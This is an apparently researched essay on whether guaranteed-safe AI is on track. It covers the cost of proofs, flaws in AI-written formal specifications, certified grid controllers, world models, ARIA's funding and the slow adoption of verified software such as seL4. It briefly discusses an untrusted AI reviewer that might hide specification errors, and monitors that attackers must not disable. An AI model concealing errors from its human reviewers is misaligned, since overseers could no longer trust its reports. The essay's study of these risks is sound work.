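The cost target may already be within reach. If Claude used as many tokens per line of proof for the libraries as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof for an 18,000-instruction program would cost about $7,000 at $25 per million tokens, or about 40 cents an instruction. This estimate is a guess that leaves out failed attempts and the experts' time. It is also for a proof about crashes, whereas the target is for a proof that the program does everything its specification requires. AI companies could settle whether the target has been met by publishing the full cost of one such project.

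When a verified program keeps changing, the time needed to repair its proof may matter more than the money. A company that discovers a security flaw wants to release the fix within hours. If repairing the proof takes 11 days, the company will release the fix without waiting for the proof, and after a few such releases the proof will no longer apply to the program in use. A good test would record how long each repair took and whether a person had to help. AI might make it easy to keep proofs up to date by writing a new one from scratch after every change. The length and ugliness of machine-written proofs would then hardly matter.

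Of the five, the neural-network milestone is the least likely to be met on time. It would require a proof about inputs nobody has chosen in advance, for a network a hundred times the size of those verified in 2022. Missing it would do limited damage to plans that use small controllers, but much more to plans to certify a general-purpose model directly.

Hostile testing is the most informative of these measures, because attackers look for whatever the people who wrote the proof overlooked. Verified software has a good record so far. According to seL4's website, researchers used about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert, a verified C compiler, produce wrong code. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they found no wrong-code errors. The verified software in DARPA's HACMS programme also withstood expert attackers. But none of those attackers had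 the AI systems of 2026, which can search for flaws in the checker and the processor model as well as in the program.

Test organisers should therefore record how each successful attack worked. If the attacker got in through an unverified part of the machine, the proof covered too little, and engineers can extend it to include that part. But if the attacker made the program violate a property that the checker had accepted, there is a fault in the checker or in the model of the machine, which could invalidate every other proof that relies on that checker or model.

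## Are formal specifications on track?

Now that AI can write many proofs, the harder question is often whether the specification requires the right thing, which no proof can show. Anthropic mostly avoided this question in its no-crash proofs by using the same simple property for every library.

Specifications are easier to improve when proofs are easy to produce. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that people can then revise a statement more often. But somebody still has to notice that a statement needs revising.

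### An empty list is in order

Suppose a company wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers. Its specification says that the output, $y$, must be in order:

$$y_i \le y_j \quad \text{whenever } i < j$$

If a specification requires only that a sorting routine's output be in order, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof that the routine meets the specification would be valid even though the routine is useless.

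The obvious fixes leave gaps too. If the output must also be as long as the input, the routine can turn [3, 1, 3] into three zeros. If the two lists must instead contain the same values, it can return [1, 3] and lose one of the 3s. Requiring every value to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input closes these gaps, leaving only [1, 3, 3]. But a company sorting orders by date might also want orders from the same day to stay in the sequence they arrived in.

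Lahiri (2026), a Microsoft researcher, uses "intent formalization" to mean translating what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. Experts can miss gaps in these specifications. *Intent Formalization* describes one for finding the elements that two lists share. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, without repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". An automated check showed that an empty list satisfied it, even when the two lists shared elements.

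As with the empty list, a power grid controller could meet its specification without doing what its designers intended. Grid frequency recovers when demand falls, so a controller that could disconnect customers might stay within NESO's frequency limits by blacking out a city.

### A limit on harm

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives an example of a specification that limits harm directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega}\Big[\exists v \in V:\ \text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S \mapsto \text{AIController})(\omega)\big) \wedge \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S \mapsto \text{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big] < 10^{-4}$$

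The specification compares two runs of the world model with the same weather, equipment failures and other unknowns, one with the AI in control and one with the AI doing nothing. The probability that at least one person comes to harm in the first run but not in the second must be below 1 in 10,000. People would have to define and approve every term.

| Term | What it stands for | A decision for the grid |
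|---|---|---|
| $V$ | The people who count | Only customers in Britain, or also people abroad who share its power cables? |
| Harmed | What counts as harm | Only injury and death, or also an hour without heating? |
| WorldModel | What follows from each action | Does it include road accidents when traffic lights fail? |
| $S$ | The part of the system under control | Only reserves, or also customers' supply? |
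| AIController | The AI that the proof covers | Does a software update need new approval? |
| DoNothing | What happens without the AI | Does nobody release reserves, or do today's operators stay in charge? |
| $\omega$ and $\Omega$ | The unknowns, and how likely each combination is | How often do power stations fail together? |
| $10^{-4}$ | The acceptable risk | Per day, per year or over the system's lifetime? |

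DoNothing could undermine the whole specification. If it means that nobody releases reserves, one power station failure could cause a huge blackout in the second run. The AI could then cause the same blackout by mistake without violating the specification, because the same people would have been harmed anyway.

Comparing the AI with today's operators fixes this but may be too strict. Suppose an AI would cut the yearly chance of a severe blackout from 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but 0.1 percentage points of the remaining risk came from blackouts that the operators would have prevented. That is ten times a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 on such blackouts, even though blackouts overall would be much rarer. Whether to accept that trade is not a mathematical question. The formula also treats harm to one person and harm to a million people as equally bad.

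The time period matters just as much. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per day allows a risk of about 3.6 per cent per year. The same limit per year is far stricter, but 100 independent systems that each just met it would have a combined risk of about 1 per cent per year.

### How good are the specifications AI writes?

Published error rates vary widely. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most alarming, from an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote verified programs using another team's method. On one set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those included no condition on what the program should return. This result reflects the method more than the model, because the example in the prompt had no such condition either. The paper's own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification,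 but 11 to 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined specifications written, mostly by older models, for 762 tasks. Only 42.3 per cent of the specifications that the verifier accepted passed all three further checks. One flawed specification was for a function that should pick the shortest list from a collection. It fixed the length of the answer but did not require the answer to come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9]. The true error rate is probably lower than these results suggest, because 55 per cent of the flagged specifications failed only the check that attempted a proof, and a failed attempt doesn't establish that a specification is wrong.

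An AI that sees the code can copy the code's mistakes into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave three models descriptions of programming problems together with 903 faulty solutions, without saying they were faulty. A good specification should make the proof of a faulty program fail. Each model wrote a specification that matched the description for only about a quarter of the programs. The most dangerous result, a faulty program that passes, was much rarer, at 4 to 9 per cent. In most of those cases, the specification described the bug as intended behaviour.

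Asking the models to work out the requirements before looking at the code raised the number of good specifications only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. But the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so these results probably understate what AI could do in late 2026.

Agents that can use tools and revise their work do far better. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three of them on CLEVER, the set of programming problems in Lean. The best, using Claude Opus 4.6, wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of the 161 problems. The researchers also found errors in 80 of the human-written reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The 98.8 per cent figure is less certain because it rests on the agents' own judgement, which the researchers inspected only for evident mistakes.

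Some low scores reflect weak proving rather than bad specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model of late 2025 passed on only 28 per cent of tasks, but the prover used to check its specifications could confirm only 30 per cent of the experts' own specifications on the test cases. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that 92 per cent of the conditions AI wrote preserved the intended behaviour, although only 31 per cent of the functions passed verification.

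For short, clearly described programs, AI-written specifications are on track and may already be better than many human ones. This is weak evidence that AI can write a good specification for a power grid, because a programming exercise comes with a description and examples of correct answers, whereas there is no agreed description of "Harmed". Even in CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues found 13 more problems whose descriptions could reasonably be read differently from the official interpretation. A more capable AI can point out such ambiguities, but only the user can say which meaning they intended.

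### Testing a specification before trusting it

A specification can be wrong because it rejects good results or because it accepts bad ones. Lahiri describes a way to test for both errors without writing the program. Testers take an input with a known correct output, check that the specification accepts it, then corrupt the output and check whether the specification rejects it.

For example, the correct output for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3]. Four damaged versions are [2, 1, 3], [1, 2], [1, 2, 4] and the empty list. The specification that requires only that the output be sorted rejects the first and accepts the other three, so it scores 25 per cent. Adding the condition that each value must appear as often as it does in the input raises the score to 100 per cent.

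Testing specifications catches many errors but not all of them. In *VerusEval*, tests rejected 23.6 per cent of the specifications that the verifier had accepted. Of those that passed every available test, the researchers could prove only 63 per cent equivalent to the reference specification.

Another method is to ask the user about the cases most likely to cause disagreement. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they give different answers. If someone asks for the elements shared by [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], TiCoder might ask whether [2, 2] is correct. In a small study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent.

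The same approach could help people define harm. A tool could find a situation that counts as harm under one definition but not another, such as an hour without heating in January, and ask which definition is right. It would be less useful for disasters nobody has imagined, and somebody has to take the time to answer each question.

### Why people may set the pace

Ammann acknowledges in a 2026 thesis for ARIA that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that humans must audit. ARIA is funding two kinds of work on this. HASH, the start-up that studied pharmaceutical supply chains, leads research into how people and AI agents can write, elicit and audit specifications together. Elicitation means helping people explain what they need, including what they know but have never written down. For auditing, Ammann wants tools that show reviewers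 unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee many more agents.

The other work concerns whose judgement the specification should reflect. ARIA funds six teams with backgrounds in fields such as economics, law and philosophy. One problem Ammann wants solved is how groups with different preferences can agree on an acceptable risk, which would give a number like $10^{-4}$ some legitimacy. Reaching that agreement takes deliberation, which can't be done as quickly as a proof search.

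Human work could limit the whole process. Suppose a project needs ten months for proofs and two for people to write and review the specification. Making the proofs instantaneous would speed the project up sixfold, but better provers could not shorten the remaining two months.

Those two months could be optimistic for a large system. Yang and colleagues' experts needed several person-weeks to write and review specifications for 164 short functions. If that meant four person-weeks, each specification took about an hour. At the same rate, 5,000 definitions for a grid would take one person two and a half working years. Definitions about the physical world are also likely to need more discussion, and Dalrymple wanted humans to review every later change.

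Reviewers with similar training can misread a requirement in the same way and all miss the same error, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Five independent reviewers who each missed half the errors would together miss only 3 per cent.

AI reviewers are the best reason to expect faster progress, since they have already found errors in half of CLEVER's human-written specifications. People can check a reported error themselves, for example by confirming that an empty list wrongly satisfies the specification, but when an AI reports no errors, they have to trust that it hasn't missed or hidden one. AI can therefore make human reviewers much more productive, but it can't safely replace them while it is untrusted.

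### Would a few conservative limits be enough?

Some critics think useful safety specifications for open-ended tasks are out of reach. Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and could have been a co-author. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he objected that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful near-future AI to argue that it is important. He called the claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible". Another commenter asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology.

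Ammann replies in the post that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people want. It can define the states a system must never enter and leave performance to a separate specification. Dalrymple's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis applies the same idea to human survival. A backup controller makes the task easier still, because the proof only has to show that the main controller never takes the system beyond the point where the backup can recover it. Ammann adds that outsiders can inspect and criticise a written specification, whereas it is often unclear how principles used in training affect a model's behaviour.

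This is a good answer for machines whose dangerous states engineers can measure, such as a drug pump giving too high a dose or a robot moving too close to a person. The performance specification is still essential, because a drone that never takes off will satisfy almost any safety limit.

Conservative limits don't resolve the question about psychology, because no sensor shows where persuasion becomes manipulation. The commenter suspected that the proposal would restrict such an AI to tasks with verifiable answers, and asked how much of the economy those tasks represent. Dalrymple later estimated 5 to 12 per cent of GDP for roughly that kind of task. A few limits may therefore be enough to certify an AI that runs a power grid, but not one that advises a government or negotiates for a company.

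### What to measure by 2028

The first thing to measure is how often independent reviewers find errors in specifications that their authors have approved. CLEVER's rate was 80 in 161 specifications, about 50 per cent. A reasonable target for the end of 2027 is below 5 per cent in a random sample of at least 100 specifications, including some for physical systems.

A low rate could mean the reviewers were careless, so organisers should also plant errors. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors and 8 real ones, they are catching about 80 per cent, which suggests there were 10 real errors and 2 remain. This assumes that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues did something similar with automated tests, which caught 82 per cent of 943 deliberate changes to specifications.

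Projects should publish reviewer hours alongside error rates, because reviewers can save time by reading less carefully. For a controller that manages real grid reserves, one sign of progress by mid-2028 would be a first review that takes under 1,000 reviewer hours and catches at least 90 per cent of planted errors. Reviewing a routine change should take less than a day. If the hours rise in proportion to the number of AI-written definitions, human review is limiting the pace.

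The last milestone is for a regulator to accept a formal specification of physical safety as evidence for an AI controller, perhaps by the end of 2028. Ammann notes that related methods are already used in aviation and railways, so acceptance for conventional software wouldn't count. The regulator would have to agree with the definitions of harm and acceptable risk, and have good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in use. A published rejection would also be useful if it showed which definitions the regulator disputed.

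## Are formal models of the physical world on track?

World models are the least developed of the three parts of guaranteed-safe AI. By late 2026, AI was proving facts about complete programs, but most published certificates for learned controllers covered simulated physical systems with only a few variables. A proof about a power grid relies on an estimated model of the grid, while a proof about a program can use an exact description of the processor.

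### A certificate for a small controller

Suppose a power station fails and leaves the grid at 49.6 hertz. An AI controller releases battery power until the frequency is back at 50. In a simplified model with invented numbers, the frequency has an 80 per cent chance each second of rising by 0.2 hertz because of the controller, and a 20 per cent chance of falling by the same amount because of further disturbances. The specification allows at most a 10 per cent chance that the frequency reaches 49.2 hertz before it returns to 50.

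The certificate is a danger score, which has to start low, equal at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rise on average from one second to the next. This one passes:

| Frequency | Score now | Expected score one second later |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 Hz | 0.0039 | No check needed, because the grid has recovered |
| 49.8 Hz | 0.0156 | 0.8 × 0.0039 + 0.2 × 0.0625 = 0.0156 |
| 49.6 Hz (start) | 0.0625 | 0.8 × 0.0156 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0625 |
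| 49.4 Hz | 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25 |
| 49.2 Hz | 1 | No check needed, because the state is already unsafe |

The average score over all possible futures cannot exceed the starting score of 0.0625. If more than 6.25 per cent of those futures reached 49.2 hertz, where the score is 1, the average would be above 0.0625. So the risk is at most 6.25 per cent, which meets the specification.

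Engineers who want certainty instead of a probability can use a barrier certificate, a function that defines a boundary between safe and unsafe states that no step of the system can cross. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that a system is safe if and only if such a function exists.

Real systems have infinitely many states, so nobody can list them all in a table. Researchers instead train one neural network as the controller and another to compute the score. A verifier then checks whole regions of states at a time.

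### When the model is wrong

Suppose the frequency falls 30 per cent of the time, not 20. The certificate is still valid for the old model, but the true risk is nearly 16 per cent, well over the limit. A proof checker can't detect this because the proof is correct.

One defence is to use a set of models, as in the OAA's infra-Bayesian design. The engineers might say only that the chance of a fall is between 20 and 30 per cent and may change from second to second. The lowest risk bound that can be certified is then 16 per cent, which is a weaker guarantee but holds for every model in the set. To get below 10 per cent, the operator would have to buy more batteries or narrow the range with better measurements. Too wide a range makes the guarantee worthless. If the chance of a fall could be as high as 50 per cent, no certificate could guarantee better than even odds.

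The other defence is run-time monitoring. If the frequency fell in 12 of 30 seconds, the 20 per cent model would look doubtful, since it predicts that many falls in only about 1 in 100 such periods. The monitor could then hand control to the backup controller.

In a stricter arrangement from Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, a verifier checks before every action that the backup could still recover the system. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once, relying on the previous check. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that such a proof needs to look only a couple of steps ahead. It still depends on a model, but the next few seconds are much easier to model correctly than the next year.

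Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is. The critic Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who likes monitoring, is therefore wrong to say it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. A more serious objection is that monitoring can test the model only on events that happen often. NESO estimates that grid frequency will fall to 49.2 hertz once in 23 years. If the true rate were once in ten years, a monitor could need decades of data to show the difference. The guarantee therefore depends most on the original model when failures are rare.

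### How large are the certified systems?

The method of training a controller together with a score of this kind comes from *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), which tested it on three control tasks. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) tried a harder problem, in which a simulated agent had to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls while random noise disturbed every step. The agent's whole state was two numbers, its horizontal and vertical position.

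A single controller trained for the whole route occasionally hit a wall, and the program could not find a certificate for it. The researchers then split the route into shorter legs and allowed up to four hours for each. Some legs still failed, including part of the simplest route. The guaranteed chance of success on the others was about 58 to 75 per cent. The route that finally worked had three legs, so even at 75 per cent each, the guaranteed chance of completing it would be only 42 per cent.

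The controllers performed better than their certificates guarantee, since none of the plotted journeys touched a wall. But no grid operator could use a 42 per cent guarantee. The same paper narrows the gap by accounting for how far the agent can move in one step. Because that distance is short, the agent needs many steps to reach danger, and the expected score shrinks at each one. In an example where the score is 100 times as high in unsafe states as at the start, including this limit lowers the maximum risk from 1 per cent to 0.13 per cent.

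*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extended such certificates to systems that change continuously. Its examples include an inverted pendulum, a rod that a neural controller must keep upright despite random disturbances. The usual version also has two variables, the rod's angle and speed.

Verification takes much more computation as variables are added. If a verifier divides each variable's range into 100 intervals, two variables give 10,000 cells to check and ten give $10^{20}$. Some methods skip many of these cells, but the basic problem remains. Ammann acknowledges in her 2026 thesis that an ordinary proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may be infeasible. She favours learned certificates like these instead, but for a large system even checking one may take too much computation unless engineers can divide the work into parts.

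### Building a large certificate from small ones

ARIA has funded research on exactly that. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give rules for combining certificates of separate components. Each component comes with an assumption $\alpha$ about its inputs and a guarantee $\gamma$ about its outputs. If $\varphi$ means that the component is in a safe state, $u(s,i)$ is its next state after input $i$, and $v(s)$ is its output, its certificate has to establish two things:

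$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s))$$

A safe component produces acceptable outputs, and it stays safe if its inputs are acceptable. Suppose a battery is safe as long as requests don't exceed 50 megawatts, and its controller is guaranteed never to request more than 40. Engineers can then connect the two without analysing them together. For ten components with 10,000 states each, they would check 100,000 states plus the connections, whereas the combined system has $10^{40}$ states.

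A second rule lets people certify a simplified model and apply the result to a detailed one, provided the simplified model correctly tracks the detailed one. This would help with power grids, where proving properties of every wire would be impractical.

Capucci and Myers concentrate on the abstract algebra and leave practical software for later. When they apply their rules to the stability of continuous systems, each connection can use up some of the safety margin, so engineers have to check that enough is left. They have not yet extended the rules to probabilistic scores like the one in the grid example. In October 2026, *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* added a theorem under which certificates for separate parts of a layered system determine a single certificate for the whole, even if one certificate concerns safety and another stability.

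The theory is progressing well, but power grids will be a demanding test of it. Every machine on a grid shares the same frequency, so the assumption about frequency in each component's model depends on how all the other components behave.

Modelling software is less advanced. Ammann's reading list includes CatColab, which the Topos Institute describes as a collaborative environment for formal, interoperable, conceptual modelling. A conceptual model can record that cold weather raises electricity demand, but a certificate also requires the size of the increase and its uncertainty. Ammann wants a common language for all of this, and compares it to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of databases. The first commercial database to use SQL, the language built on Codd's idea, came out in 1979. AI could make the equivalent step much faster, but ARIA's programme runs only until the end of 2027.

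### Results from the physical-application teams

ARIA's 2024 call for applications offered £5.4 million for ten teams to work out what users needed, and planned £8.4 million for a second phase about a year later. The first phase was not meant to put a certified controller into service, so its results should be judged as preparation.

The pharmaceutical supply-chain project, SAILS, has reported the most. HASH leads it with computer scientists at Oxford, according to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025). Supply chains are a good test for formal models because mistakes spread. Ink & Switch, a research lab that has studied the problem for ARIA, gives the example of a surge in vaccine demand when labour and refrigerated transport are both scarce. A decision that looks sensible at one factory can cause a shortage several stages later, or displace another essential medicine.

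The team has conducted interviews, developed mathematical models, built a library of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses of the technology. ARIA reports that it is now working with companies to build and test products, but lists no certified controller among the results.

HASH's public report on the project also describes creating representative synthetic data for modelling and experiments. Synthetic data is useful for developing tools, but a certificate for a real supply chain would need that chain's own stock levels, delays and failure rates, which companies may be reluctant to share.

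Oxford also leads the grid project, SAGEflex. Over the next decade Britain will connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* estimates that together they could provide as much flexibility as several large power stations. One central computer could not direct them all, so researchers want many AI controllers to learn to coordinate. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* says that grid operators have not adopted such controllers because they lack safety guarantees. The project's published descriptions explain how the researchers hope to change this, but contain no results yet.

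### Five rungs for grid balancing

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists five increasing problem sizes, from $n_1$ to $n_5$. He meant the list for choosing applications, since a good one would offer problems at every size, but it can also measure progress. He didn't give numbers for the sizes, so the grid examples and dates below are one reasonable way to fill them in.

| Rung | Dalrymple's description | Example in grid balancing | On track if certified by |
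|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | Almost trivial | One battery correcting one frequency | Already within reach |
| $n_2$ | Solvable by analysis, but tricky | Five generators and batteries, with about ten variables | End of 2027 |
| $n_3$ | Useful, but routine for existing methods | A local network with 100 devices | End of 2028 |
| $n_4$ | At the limit of what is practical | A region with 100,000 devices | End of 2030 |
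| $n_5$ | A game-changer | All of Great Britain, with millions of devices | Before grid operators rely on uncertified AI |

Certified learned controllers have reached the first rung in size, since the nine rooms and the pendulum are about that big, although neither is a grid. Operators already balance the whole country's grid without certificates, so the ladder measures how much of that job a certified learned controller could do.

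Grid balancing is the kind of well-understood but complex problem that Dalrymple wanted. It cost £7 billion in 2022/23, according to ARIA (2024), so a 3 per cent improvement would save about £200 million a year.

The upper rungs may be easier to model than they seem, despite containing so many devices, because a model can treat similar devices as a group. If a million electric cars each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being plugged in, the total would almost always be within 1,500 of half a million. But cars aren't independent, because a cheap overnight tariff or a faulty software update could switch on most of them in the same minute. Learned controllers that react to the same signal could also make devices switch on together in new ways that don't appear in past data.

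A rung should count only if the model also passes a test on real-world data. Modellers could publish ranges they expect to contain 99 per cent of outcomes, then compare them with 1,000 hours of data they had never seen. About ten misses would be fine, whereas 30 would show that the model was overconfident. The ranges also have to be narrow enough to support a useful certificate, since a team could otherwise pass by making them very wide.

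### Missing data and unmodellable detail

The most detailed case against formal models of the physical world is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 article by Andrew Dickson. He begins by arguing that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain faults, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

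Dickson then argues that the most serious threats involve too much detail to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, he says, researchers would have to simulate an entire human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading team simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Even with a perfect model, nobody could collect the data needed to start the simulation. Google's scientists spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

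Ammann replied in 2025 that a safety proof needs a model that is true, but not necessarily precise. Dalrymple later answered the chemistry objection in much the same way. A model might only put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. Ammann calls this a sound over-approximation, and the 20 to 30 per cent range in the grid example is a small example. Over-approximation largely answers the argument about missing data, at least for machines, since NESO doesn't need to know which kettles are on.

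Ammann's answer on viruses is less convincing. She suggests modelling tiny patches of cell membrane to check whether any protein that a virus makes could help it enter a human cell. If none could, she argues, the virus is harmless. The test would also ban some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. But Dickson had pointed out that DNA can do harm by other routes, such as being inserted directly into a cell. Ammann's model would have to cover those routes too before anyone could call a sequence safe. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk that Ammann was also answering, that scientists don't know the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA.

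In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro explains that he and Tegmark want a biosafety board to approve a list of DNA sequences and a synthesiser that provably makes nothing else. They never wanted a machine to work out which DNA is dangerous. Their approach is much more feasible because the proof concerns a machine that people designed, rather than biology. However, researchers couldn't make a new sequence until the board had approved it.

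Omohundro's general answer to Dickson is to design for proof, but this has limits too. One commenter on Dickson's article pointed out that proving a program does its own job is far easier than proving it can't harm anything else. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere, and no proof could rule that out without a model of the server.

Another commenter doubted that anyone can derive reliable engineering models from fundamental physics. Engineers mostly use approximations tested by experiment, and overbuild their systems to suppress the effects those approximations leave out. This practice may help formal verification of engineered systems, because overbuilding makes the real system behave more like its model, though the commenter thought it would be fatal to verification. A grid operator can add batteries until the uncertain physics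 hardly matters, but nobody can make a virus or public opinion fit a model this way.

Ammann and Dickson disagree less than they seem to. Dickson allows that people may obtain guarantees about rough approximations of a system over short periods, and Ammann would accept that if the approximations erred on the safe side. She also excludes chatbots, chaotic systems and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They still disagree about whether the remaining applications matter enough. Ammann thinks that securing grids, supply chains and other infrastructure would make society much harder to attack, while Dickson thinks the threats of greatest concern all involve people and biology.

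Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration prove him wrong. Another commenter thought this unfair less than a year after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* came out, when ARIA was funding projects that would test the approach. That defence was reasonable in early 2025, but it is weaker now that ARIA has cancelled the second phase, in which those tests would have taken place.

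### What the turn to cybersecurity costs

ARIA's decision to put cybersecurity first delays formal models of the physical world more than any other part of guaranteed-safe AI. The first phase of physical applications received about 9 per cent of the programme's budget, and the eight cybersecurity projects now have four times as much. Some of the cybersecurity work will carry over, because a grid controller needs secure software, a reliable proof checker and a monitor that attackers can't disable. But a team that verifies Android code learns nothing about how often power stations fail together and gives grid operators no reason to trust a model.

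World models will most likely fall at least two years behind verification. A team that began in early 2028, as soon as ARIA's modelling tools were ready, would be doing well if it certified a controller for 100 devices by the end of 2029, a year later than the date in the table. If the shorter forecasts are right, AI will have automated AI research by then.

A university group could attempt the second rung in 2027 with published methods, without waiting for ARIA. A simulated grid with ten variables requires no operator's data or regulator's permission.

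## How long would adoption take once the tools work?

A certified controller starts to protect a power grid when the grid's operator relies on it, not when it works in a university simulation. Dalrymple's original aim required certified systems in most of the places where AI could do serious harm, so forecasts of general AI should be compared with the date when those systems are widely used. The adoption lag between a successful demonstration and wide use has often been long for verified software, even when the demonstration went very well.

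### A helicopter that attackers could not take over

HACMS, the DARPA programme whose verified flight software withstood expert attackers, is a good test case of adoption because its technical results were strong. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA paired an open-source quadcopter, on which every researcher could try tools, with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A team of professional attackers first spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

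Three 18-month phases followed, and the attackers returned at the end of each. In the first, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). They proved that the new software had none of the memory errors that attackers commonly exploit, and that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that every genuine message reaching the quadcopter would eventually reach its motor controller. The attackers then had another six weeks and could not get in.

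The second phase was more realistic because owners can rarely replace all of a vehicle's software. The researchers left the camera's software unverified and used the seL4 microkernel to isolate it from everything needed for flight. They then gave the attackers complete control of the camera's section of the computer. During a quadcopter flight, the attackers destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* records that the Little Bird helicopter was flying with seL4 by October 2015. The flight tests came 18 months ahead of schedule. DARPA also let the attackers target the helicopter while two test pilots were aboard. The attackers failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it handled.

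The attackers in the tests could not physically tamper with the vehicles, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Within those limits, the tests seem very persuasive.

### Ten years after the flight

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs of correctness. Companies would then learn to produce them to win contracts, and would use the same skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress responded to HACMS only with a clause directing the Pentagon to study such methods.

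By April 2025 DARPA had applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and the armed services had adopted many of the tools, but DARPA was still calling for broader adoption. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) reports that in June the US Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone as the first pilot project in a new programme to spread the tools. Nearly ten years after Little Bird flew with seL4, the Air Force was still running a trial, and it had picked the Reaper partly because the technical and cultural barriers were low.

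Civilian use has also been slow. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the carmaker NIO has used the microkernel in mass-produced electric cars since 2024, 15 years after its creators announced the proof. seL4 also runs in national security systems. Most successful deployments needed either close help from the creators or several graduates of their university, so few companies could have deployed it on their own.

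### Other cases with dates

Most of the dates in this table come from National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025).

| Software | Starting point | In use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, in mass-produced cars | Proof announced in 2009 | 2024 | 15 years |
| CompCert, a verified compiler, in aviation | First release in 2005 | Work still under way in 2017; Airbus a user by 2025 | At least 12 years |
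| iFACTS, for British air traffic control | Work began in 2006 | 2011 | 5 years |
| Amazon's access-control engine | Decision in 2019 | Early 2024 | About 5 years |
| Project Everest's cryptographic code | Work began in 2016 | In Firefox and the Linux kernel by 2025 | 9 years at most |

seL4 and CompCert were finished products that then had to find users. iFACTS and the Amazon engine had a customer from the start, and their five years include writing the software and proving it correct. AI could now do much of that work in weeks, so five years is probably too long for a similar project today. On the other hand, the table contains only successes. Many verified systems never found a user at all, so the typical lag is longer than these cases suggest.

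The Amazon engine controls who may access what across more than 200 cloud services, and it runs over a billion times a second. Its developers wrote and proved it in Dafny, then translated it into ordinary Java so that colleagues who didn't know Dafny could review and debug it. Project Everest similarly translated its proved code into C, so the teams that adopted it could keep their existing tools.

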